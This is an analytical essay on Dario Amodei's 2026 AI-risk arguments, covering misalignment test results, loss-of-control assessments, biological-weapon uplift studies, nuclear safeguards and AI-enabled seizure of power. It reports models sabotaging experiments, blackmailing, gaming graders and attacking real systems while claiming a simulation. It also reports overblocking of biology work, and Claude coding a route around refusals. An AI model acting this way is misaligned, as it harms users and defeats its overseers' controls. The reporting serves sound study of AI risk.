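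Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so there was little sign that suspicion made it behave better. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, and a model can suspect a test without saying so.

In January, Amodei worried that a model might behave well in a test because it thought it was being watched. The case of Claude Mythos 5 points to the opposite danger, that a model may behave badly because it thinks it is in a test and nothing is at stake. During a test that Anthropic believed was offline, the model attacked real computer systems while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value, but later concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task. Fresh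 copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them individual pieces of the evidence. When researchers edited the record to make the reality clearer, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable.

Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not detect misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The company found no sign that any of the models involved in such incidents had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to escape oversight. They were reckless in doing what people had asked, which is very different from turning against people.

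In January, Amodei thought that training Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution was a realistic goal for 2026. Anthropic may have come close if only break-ins are counted, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found only four incidents of this severity. But that search would not have counted lesser lapses, and "almost never" may not be good enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe with a single lapse.

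### What contrived tests can show

Sceptics accuse Anthropic and others of entrapment, saying that they build artificial situations that practically invite a model to misbehave, then act surprised when it does. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. The model that came to see itself as bad had learned to cheat in real training environments, not ones researchers had designed to elicit cheating.

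His reply has grown stronger since January because his own company has found many of the traps he had guessed existed. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month to inspect them, and it says it flagged more than 10 percent. The faults ranged from opportunities to cheat to tasks that didn't work, so not all of them were traps of the kind Amodei means.

The sceptics have a stronger case about the numbers. Opus 4's 96 percent blackmail rate is almost no guide to how often an AI agent in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone, just as a crash test doesn't show how often drivers hit walls. Lynch and colleagues openly say that they went looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, often with particular models in mind, and they warn against using 20 runs to rank models.

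According to Veiga, some observers made a similar complaint about the incidents outside the laboratory, noting that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails beforehand. Anthropic agrees that its usual safeguards would have added a layer of protection, but says Claude should behave properly even when other defences fail. Both points are sound, because the missing safeguards help explain how the models were able to do harm but not why they went ahead.

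### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, is the most authoritative assessment of this evidence. Its strict definition of loss of control, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that one or more AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. None of the experiments or incidents described here meets that definition.

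According to Veiga's summary, current systems show early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that could enable a loss of control, and the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that abilities which could undermine human control had improved in tests since January 2025, and that some models could distinguish a test from real use. According to the report, there was not enough evidence to determine whether today's behaviour would lead to a loss of control.

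They published in February, before the incidents of the summer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which appeared in August, repeats that current abilities are insufficient, but it cites the February report for this, so it is not independent confirmation. A separate review in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), scored the evidence and rated loss-of-control scenarios weakly plausible. It attributes the low rating to immature tests and warns against taking it as a sign of low risk.

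All of this is compatible with what Amodei wrote in January, because he was describing AI that did not yet exist. It doesn't support the claim that AI can already escape human control, and it offers no reassurance about the models of 2027.

### Critics who think he understates the danger

Many of Amodei's sharpest critics are more worried than he is. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's account of the power-seeking argument a "clear strawmanning" and quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's best-known advocates. Yudkowsky had long used the example of a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. He says he chose a single goal to keep the explanation simple, and that an AI with a hundred different goals would behave the same way.

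Yudkowsky is right that Amodei can't refute the argument by showing that models have complicated personalities, because someone with a hundred wishes finds money at least as useful as someone with one. Amodei's point about methods holds up better, since most people with many wishes have learned not to rob banks to fulfill them.

Mowshowitz replies that an AI that cared about virtue, or one that followed rules, would still conclude that more power would help it. He also expects a model's humanlike quirks to fall away as it becomes more capable, because he sees them as ways of coping with its limitations. As evidence, he says the same happens to people who become advanced enough in a narrow field. This is weak evidence for a prediction about minds unlike any that exist, but Amodei also has no direct evidence that the personalities of today's models would survive as models become more capable.

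Recent research partly supports Amodei's critics. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on a study of "reward-seeking" and found that reinforcement learning can increase it, producing models that may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will earn a higher reward. OpenAI says that several companies' frontier models have reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. The Claude model that Anthropic trained on flawed tasks was also strongly motivated to score well. These models look more like systems that training has pushed towards one overriding aim than like Amodei's evil masterminds, though their aim is to get a good grade, which is far from seeking world domination.

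Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40 percent, has a different objection. He argues that Amodei expects rapid progress but still draws his conclusions from current models, which may be a poor guide to their successors. Greenblatt thinks AI that automates its own development could soon become vastly more capable than people, and that today's methods would not work on it. In his view, people could not follow what it was doing even after careful investigation, so they could hardly correct it.

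Amodei has made a similar point. In September he wrote that slowing AI down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", because the models of the time were too simple. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Greenblatt could reply that today's models may seem just as simple compared with a superintelligence. Amodei's argument in January is consistent with that reply, since he expected hidden traps to be especially likely when AI went from being less powerful than people to more powerful.

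The critics also object to the word "doomerism". Mowshowitz considers it a slur, and blames the backlash against safety campaigners mainly on businesses and other powerful interests. Greenblatt agrees that some alarmists are unreasonable, but says Amodei should not confuse them with everyone who thinks the risk is very high. That group includes some of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Amodei acknowledged that many people had thought about AI risk in an "analytic and sober way" for years. But he didn't name the people he was criticising, so readers can't tell which pessimists he takes seriously.

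Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who says the AI industry reverses the burden of proof by asking critics to prove that AI will destroy the world, when companies should have to show that it won't. The January essay is open to this charge, since Amodei faulted the pessimists for lacking "definitive proof" while he went on building the technology. By September he had moved some way towards Stewart's position, and wanted companies to take enough time to align their models and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

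## Biological weapons: the misuse he fears most

Even an AI with no aims of its own could help a terrorist start an epidemic. Of all the ways individuals and small groups might use AI to kill, Amodei worries by far the most about biological weapons, because they could do so much damage and are so hard to defend against.

### The 2023 testimony

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, presented to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, Amodei (2023) sorted the dangers of AI by how soon they might arrive. He said that bias and misinformation were already problems and that a threat to humanity as a whole was further off. He asked the senators to concentrate on the risks two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science for people to cause large-scale destruction with it, particularly through biology.

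Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. They found that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps that depend on this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei called this "the first, nascent signs of risk". He predicted that in two to three years, unless developers added safeguards, there would be a substantial risk of AI filling in all the missing pieces, which would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack. In his spoken remarks he called this "a grave threat to U.S. national security", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

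Outsiders could not check the finding, because Amodei described it only in outline and offered senators the details in private. His extrapolation is easier to examine. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates make AI roughly 6 to 20 times more powerful each year, and between about 30 and 8,000 times more powerful after two to three years. That range is too wide to help much in predicting when a model will master a particular laboratory step.

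The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that people had already used AI in attacks, though not biological ones. The absence of biological attacks doesn't refute the forecast, which was about what AI could do without safeguards, and several companies had installed safeguards by then. He thought models could nearly provide the knowledge needed for the whole process, or might already be able to. But in June he still wrote that serious biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks that had already arrived. By his own account, then, he was right about where the risk was heading but probably expected it a little too soon.

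### Ability and motive

Amodei makes his fullest argument in his January essay, starting from a point the computer scientist Bill Joy made about 25 years earlier. Killing on a huge scale requires both the ability and the wish to do it. A disturbed loner may have the wish, but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable personality and a great deal to lose. Amodei thinks the people most able to cause a catastrophe may even be among the least likely to want one.

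He names some exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei believes making or obtaining one was beyond even their abilities.

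AI could break this pattern by giving an expert's ability to someone who has only the motive. Amodei worries more about a model guiding an untrained person through the process, as technical support would, than about it reciting facts. The person could try something, report what went wrong and try again with the model's help, perhaps over weeks or months. Amodei fears that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they all had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

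Amodei would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. But he considers the total risk across millions of people over several years serious, and casualties could reach the millions or more.

Amodei's historical examples only partly fit his argument. Ivins had expert training and apparently the motive too, so one person sometimes has both without help from AI. Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members and still killed far fewer people than Amodei fears, which suggests that a mass attack is hard even for a capable group. Amodei could reply that AI might remove this difficulty.

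### The threat to all life

Amodei's most extreme example is "mirror life", organisms that could destroy all life on Earth. The molecules in living things have a "handedness", so they differ from their mirror images as a left glove differs from a right one. Life on Earth uses molecules of only one kind, and mirror life would be made from the opposite kind. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned about research that might lead to it.

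The danger of mirror organisms is that nothing could digest them. Enzymes have to fit the biological material they break down, and existing enzymes might not fit a mirror organism. If such an organism could reproduce, it might spread uncontrollably and crowd out other life, in the worst case all of it.

Amodei acknowledges substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could create such an organism and what it would do. The report that accompanied the scientists' letter concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created in one to a few decades. Amodei suggests that an AI far more capable than any in January 2026 might discover how to make them much sooner and help someone do it.

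Amodei argues that this scenario deserves to be taken seriously because the consequences would be so large. That is a good reason to study mirror life and to be careful with research that leads towards it, but a weaker reason to rank it above other remote catastrophes, because anyone can make an unlikely event look urgent by imagining a bad enough outcome. The scientists' warning gives the scenario a serious basis in biology, but the part about AI is Amodei's own conjecture.

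### Anthropic's uplift trials

Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools such as a search engine. To measure it, researchers give one group AI and another only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. Researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory task.

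Anthropic ran trials of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Novices used a version of the model without the usual restrictions, and biosecurity experts graded their work. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the model performed significantly better than both Google and earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that participants with the model produced plans that scored 2.53 times as high as those of people with only the internet.

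Anthropic described the stronger safeguards it added to Opus 4 as a precaution. It hadn't concluded that the model was dangerous, but it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the new measures, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3, were meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent anyone from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

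Amodei later described the results in stronger terms, writing in January 2026 that as of mid-2025 models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The 2.53 figure falls within that range, but it comes from scoring written plans. A plan that scores twice as high does not make success twice as likely, and building a biological weapon involves far more than following a plan.

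Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that such tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. The tests arguably missed the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the idea. The paper still judged Anthropic largely justified in adding the safeguards, because the danger was plausible and the tests could not settle the question. It suggested that settling it would require watching people work in a laboratory.

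### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

AI models had by then beaten experts on several written tests of biology, including tests of how to plan an experiment and work out why one has failed. Novices can gain some of this ability by using the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which people without expertise worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets also had scores from experts without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were apparently not getting the best results from them.

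Results from real laboratories are much less dramatic. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic procedure, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 participants.

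Most of the participants were undergraduates, and few had much biology experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. No separate programs screened the models' answers for dangerous content, so the trial came closer to measuring what AI could do than what companies would normally allow.

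Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes in total, the difference means very little. The results are consistent with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the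 range includes the possibility that AI made no difference or made success less likely.

Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, which novices would have had trouble noticing.

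This trial is the best evidence that Amodei's 2023 forecast had not come true after two years. If AI could have supplied everything an untrained person lacked, the group that had it should have done far better. The trial is much weaker evidence about late 2026, because developers have released several generations of models since it was run. An attacker might also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks, though probably without a fully equipped laboratory.

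### What a small uplift means

How alarming a relative uplift is depends on the chance it multiplies. Suppose an untrained person who tries to make a biological weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. An uplift of 1.42 would raise the chance to 1.42 in 10,000, a 42 percent increase that amounts to only one extra success in about 24,000 attempts.

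Now suppose 1,000 people try over several years. If each has a chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000.

| Uplift from AI | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1.42-fold, the estimate of Hong and colleagues | 0.0142% | 13.2% |
| 2.62-fold, the top of their range | 0.0262% | 23.1% |
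| 100-fold | 1% | over 99.9% |

The modest uplift adds nearly four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed a million people, each attempt with AI would cause, on average, 42 more deaths than an attempt without it. But these results depend heavily on the invented chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. If that chance were one in a billion, even a hundredfold uplift would leave only a 0.01 percent chance that any of the 1,000 people succeeded.

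Amodei fears the case in the last row of the table, where AI turns a nearly hopeless attempt into a realistic one. The laboratory trial found no such effect, but it could not have detected one. In the trial, 6.6 percent of the people without AI completed the core tasks, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the uplift would have been only about 15-fold. Detecting a larger effect would require tasks that almost nobody can do without AI.

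AI could also increase the number of attempts by making the project look feasible to people who would otherwise have dismissed it. When success is this unlikely, ten times as many attempts add about as much risk as making each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. Trials that recruit volunteers can't measure how many more people would try.

### The objections and his replies

Amodei says sceptics have retreated from one objection to another. In 2023 they argued that everything an attacker needed was already on Google. He says this was never true, because genomes are freely available but certain key steps and much of the practical know-how are not. Zhang's study partly supports him, because both groups could search the internet and the one with AI did far better. But the study tested them on computer-based problems, and a biological project involves much more than finding the right answer.

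The sceptics then argued that a model might explain the theory but couldn't help anyone acquire a weapon, because much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and hard to put into words. Amodei answers with Anthropic's measurements and his comparison to technical support. For the models of 2025, the sceptics have the stronger argument. The novices in the laboratory trial had an adviser of the kind he describes for eight weeks. They sent it an average of 23 messages a day, and 60 percent of them uploaded pictures for it to examine, but they seldom completed the work. Better models may give better advice, but it is still unclear how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the advice and how much from a lack of manual skill.

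Other people point out that society could stop an attacker without restricting AI. For example, companies that make genetic material to order could check what their customers are buying. Amodei notes that US law doesn't require such checks, and he supports making them compulsory. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing material from a dangerous virus. He sees screening as an addition to AI safeguards, not a replacement. This seems right, since neither is reliable alone, and screening works even against attackers who use an AI model with no safeguards.

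The objection Amodei considers best, though he has rarely heard it, is that AI might make biological attacks possible without anyone wanting to carry them out. On this view, attackers would run a serious risk of infecting themselves, they couldn't control who caught the disease, and the attack wouldn't satisfy military fantasies. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals, who would gain the most from AI's help, probably don't have the patience.

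He accepts all this and still calls it "very flimsy protection". Even a very rare motive could lead to an attack if it arose once. Motives can also change for no obvious reason, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have put enormous time and effort into killing. Advances in biology might one day allow more selective attacks, which would appeal to people with other motives.

That last reply is true, but it leaves out how much the rarity of the motive reduces the risk. In the example above, if only 10 people tried instead of 1,000, the chance of success with an uplift of 1.42 would be 0.14 percent rather than 13.2 percent. Neither Amodei nor his critics have an estimate of how many people would try.

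### The cases of September 2026

Until 2026 the public debate relied almost entirely on trials and hypothetical attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. The company believed it was the first private firm to publish such evidence. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect scientists who may have meant no harm, so outsiders can't verify its account.

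In May 2026 Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and they planned to work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform's developers sent it to a competitor's model instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developers presented the job as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

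Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this kind of work on its better models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The company judged that the weaker models' help was mainly clerical.

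In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that smallpox belongs to, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The safeguards allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that might become either medicines or poisons. Claude helped largely without interruption, as Anthropic had intended, because it had designed the safeguards to keep novices away from known weapons.

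Unlike the disturbed loner in Amodei's essay, these researchers were working scientists, several with state support, who already had the skills he feared AI would give to amateurs. Their cases better fit a point he made only in passing, that AI could help experts do greater harm. They also show how much harder that problem is, because an expert's request for help with a weapon can look exactly like a request for help with a vaccine. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

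Amodei described these findings more dramatically than his company had. In the CBS interview a few days later, according to 龙's translation, he said that Anthropic had just published a report about people misusing AI to develop biological weapons, and that he woke every morning to reports of such attempts. Anthropic had explicitly declined to say that the scientists intended harm. It presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls, not that an attack was imminent. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The published cases don't support Amodei's description, though he may have been thinking of unpublished threat reports.

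### What the safeguards cost and what they miss

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse any help with biological weapons, which is one of the few things its constitution absolutely prohibits. Amodei accepts that people can trick any model into breaking its rules, so since mid-2025 the company has also used classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. He says the classifiers have generally held up well even against sophisticated attacks.

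The classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of operating some models, and Amodei worries that competition will push companies to drop them. A company saves money by removing its classifiers, while the whole world shares the added risk, and in January nothing required companies to keep them. He thought it might soon be time for a law aimed specifically at biological weapons.

Anthropic's restrictions also affect legitimate biologists. Amodei told CBS that people mocked him on social media almost every day, and that biology students complained they couldn't use Anthropic's models. He said he would rather be mocked than wake up to find that someone had used Claude to kill people.

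The students had a point. A month before the interview, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had made its new model block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because it had been stopping too much harmless work. Amodei's reply explains why he wants strict safeguards, but it would justify almost any degree of strictness. If AI can speed up medicine as much as he believes, excessive caution also harms people by delaying treatments. After the change, the model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can heal or harm, so the remaining restrictions fell mostly on people who study dangerous diseases.

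Anthropic now thinks that classifiers alone can't solve this, because the text of a request doesn't reliably show what the person intends. It wants to offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). These checks would let a virologist at a known hospital do more than an anonymous customer. They would be less useful against someone like Ivins, who was a trusted researcher with strong credentials.

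A company's safeguards cover only its own models. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that attackers might build their own AI, steal it, or adapt a model that anyone can download. Anthropic has since found that Chinese companies were using Claude's answers to train their own models, which don't have Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's research suggests that models trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers concern biology.

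Amodei therefore wants better defences against disease, such as early detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine development. He expects these to give only limited help for now, because a disease spreads by itself, while governments have to organise testing and vaccination for millions of people, usually after much of the damage is done. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because even dictators have reason to fear a plague. In September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on biological weapons made with AI.

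## Nuclear weapons and the seizure of power

Amodei has said far less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones, though summaries of his warnings often list the two together. When he listed the main risks of AI in September 2026, the forms of misuse he named were cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Stanciuc reports that the ban Amodei proposed to the UN that month was on biological weapons made with AI. The compulsory tests he proposed in June would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make these dangers arrive sooner, and none would concern nuclear weapons.

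Amodei has briefly mentioned that AI might help someone build a nuclear weapon, and he has compared AI itself to nuclear weapons as a problem for governments. He has also warned that a state with powerful AI might no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation. This warning is part of his larger argument that AI could let a government or a company seize power permanently.

### Helping someone build a bomb

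In the January essay, Amodei wrote that much of what he said about biology also applied to cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology. He did not elaborate, but he quoted a passage from Bill Joy that suggests one reason why Amodei worries less about nuclear weapons than about biology. Joy wrote that building nuclear weapons had required protected information and "effectively unavailable" raw materials, whereas newer technologies such as genetics would not need rare materials or large facilities.

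A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either requires an industrial plant that is expensive and hard to hide, so someone who learned every step from an AI model would still lack the material for a bomb. An attacker using a virus would need very little to begin with, because a virus copies itself.

Knowledge is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* points out that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. AI might matter more to a government that already had the uranium but lacked good engineers, though Amodei has not made that argument.

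### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Amodei has said little about this danger, but Anthropic has had its models tested for it. In April 2024 the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The agency's experts tried to draw dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

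A private company has trouble testing for nuclear secrets that it isn't allowed to know, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally share. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company turned the list into a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts to protect its users' privacy. It used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked the results.

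The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Of all its labels, 96.2 percent were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that the classifier had passed the other 5.2 percent of harmful conversations as benign.

About 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful, since the classifier's only errors were the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8 percent of all prompts. A set of 300 prompts would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 4 percent.

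That matters because almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear subjects is innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100,000 such conversations are dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The classifier would catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic ran into this problem when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless.

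The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. At launch it was experimental and monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. Anthropic planned to share the method with other AI companies.

Anthropic also supplies Claude to one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* describes the lab's use of Claude in general terms, as processing complex data and exploring new research directions. The arrangement fits Amodei's view that democracies should use AI to defend themselves.

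### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power deters attack by keeping some weapons, often on submarines, that would survive an attack and let it strike back. Amodei says he is "not totally sure" this would work against a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He suggests that powerful AI might be able to detect and destroy the submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on that.

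Destroying the submarines would be extremely hard, because the attacker would have to find nearly all of them. If a country had ten submarines at sea and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance against each, the chance that at least one survived would be almost one in ten, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. But this calculation assumes that each hunt is independent. A new detection method could expose the whole fleet at once, which is the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind.

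Scholars of nuclear strategy disagree about how safe nuclear arsenals are from attack. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, 2017) argued that better sensors, computers and missile guidance were already making them easier to find and destroy. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, 2025) argued that AI was unlikely to end deterrence, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success and the defender could take countermeasures.

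Physics supports the sceptics for now. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Even a brilliant analyst can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. However, the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War by listening for them, until the Soviet Union built quieter ones. AI could help navies detect submarines or make their own harder to detect.

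A country whose warning satellites were attacked could still retaliate from submarines after missiles had landed. The greater danger may be that a government whose satellites suddenly failed would assume a nuclear attack had begun.

Amodei has a better argument that doesn't depend on submarines. A country might lose its independence gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Nuclear weapons deter invasions and nuclear strikes, but they have never been much use against spies or propaganda. Even an open attack might not provoke a nuclear response, because a government might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones.

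### Power that nobody can take back

Amodei thinks people should worry "likely substantially more" about AI being used to seize power than about terrorists using it. He worries about small groups using AI for destruction, because a weak attacker can do great harm if defence is difficult. But seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so there he focuses on actors who are already strong.

Amodei's argument begins with a weakness of dictatorships, their need for people to carry out orders. An army of machines might not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. In August 1991, for example, Communist hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

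He describes four tools that a government could use:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by a powerful AI, could defeat any army and follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance. AI could break into most computer systems, read the world's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly expressed dissent.
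- Propaganda. An AI that got to know someone over months or years could learn to shape all of that person's opinions.
- Strategy. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a ruler on diplomacy and war, and on how best to use the other tools.

Amodei answers the objection that defences would improve too by arguing that only a country with comparably powerful AI could build them, and that recursive self-improvement might make the leader impossible to catch. He adds that even if several states had equally powerful AI, each could use it to repress its own people, who would have none. He compares this outcome to the rival tyrannies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

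The argument is convincing about why AI could make a dictatorship more stable, but less convincing about why it would make one permanent. Dictators also fall because their generals or ministers turn on them, and somebody would still have to control the drones. Amodei fears that AI will leave "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which could let a handful of people take over a state. But those people could also fall out with one another.

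### The actors he fears

Amodei ranks the possible culprits in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. He says the Chinese people themselves are the most likely to suffer.
2. Democracies with advanced AI. They need some of these tools for defence but could turn them on their own citizens. AI needs so few people to operate it that it might get around the usual legal protections.
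3. Undemocratic countries with large datacentres. They don't develop frontier AI, but they could seize the datacentres that foreign companies have built on their territory.
4. AI companies. They have the computers and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could "brainwash" through their products.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone* called AI companies the "next big AI risk to humanity" in its headline. Amodei had called them the "next tier of risk", after three kinds of government. He thinks they are less dangerous than governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to seize power is illegal. This reasoning is sound, even though he runs an AI company and might be expected to rank them last.

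By June he was giving them more weight. He cited the East India Company, which came to act like a state, and wrote that soon neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. He offered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one model of restraint, but thought the industry should look for stronger ones.

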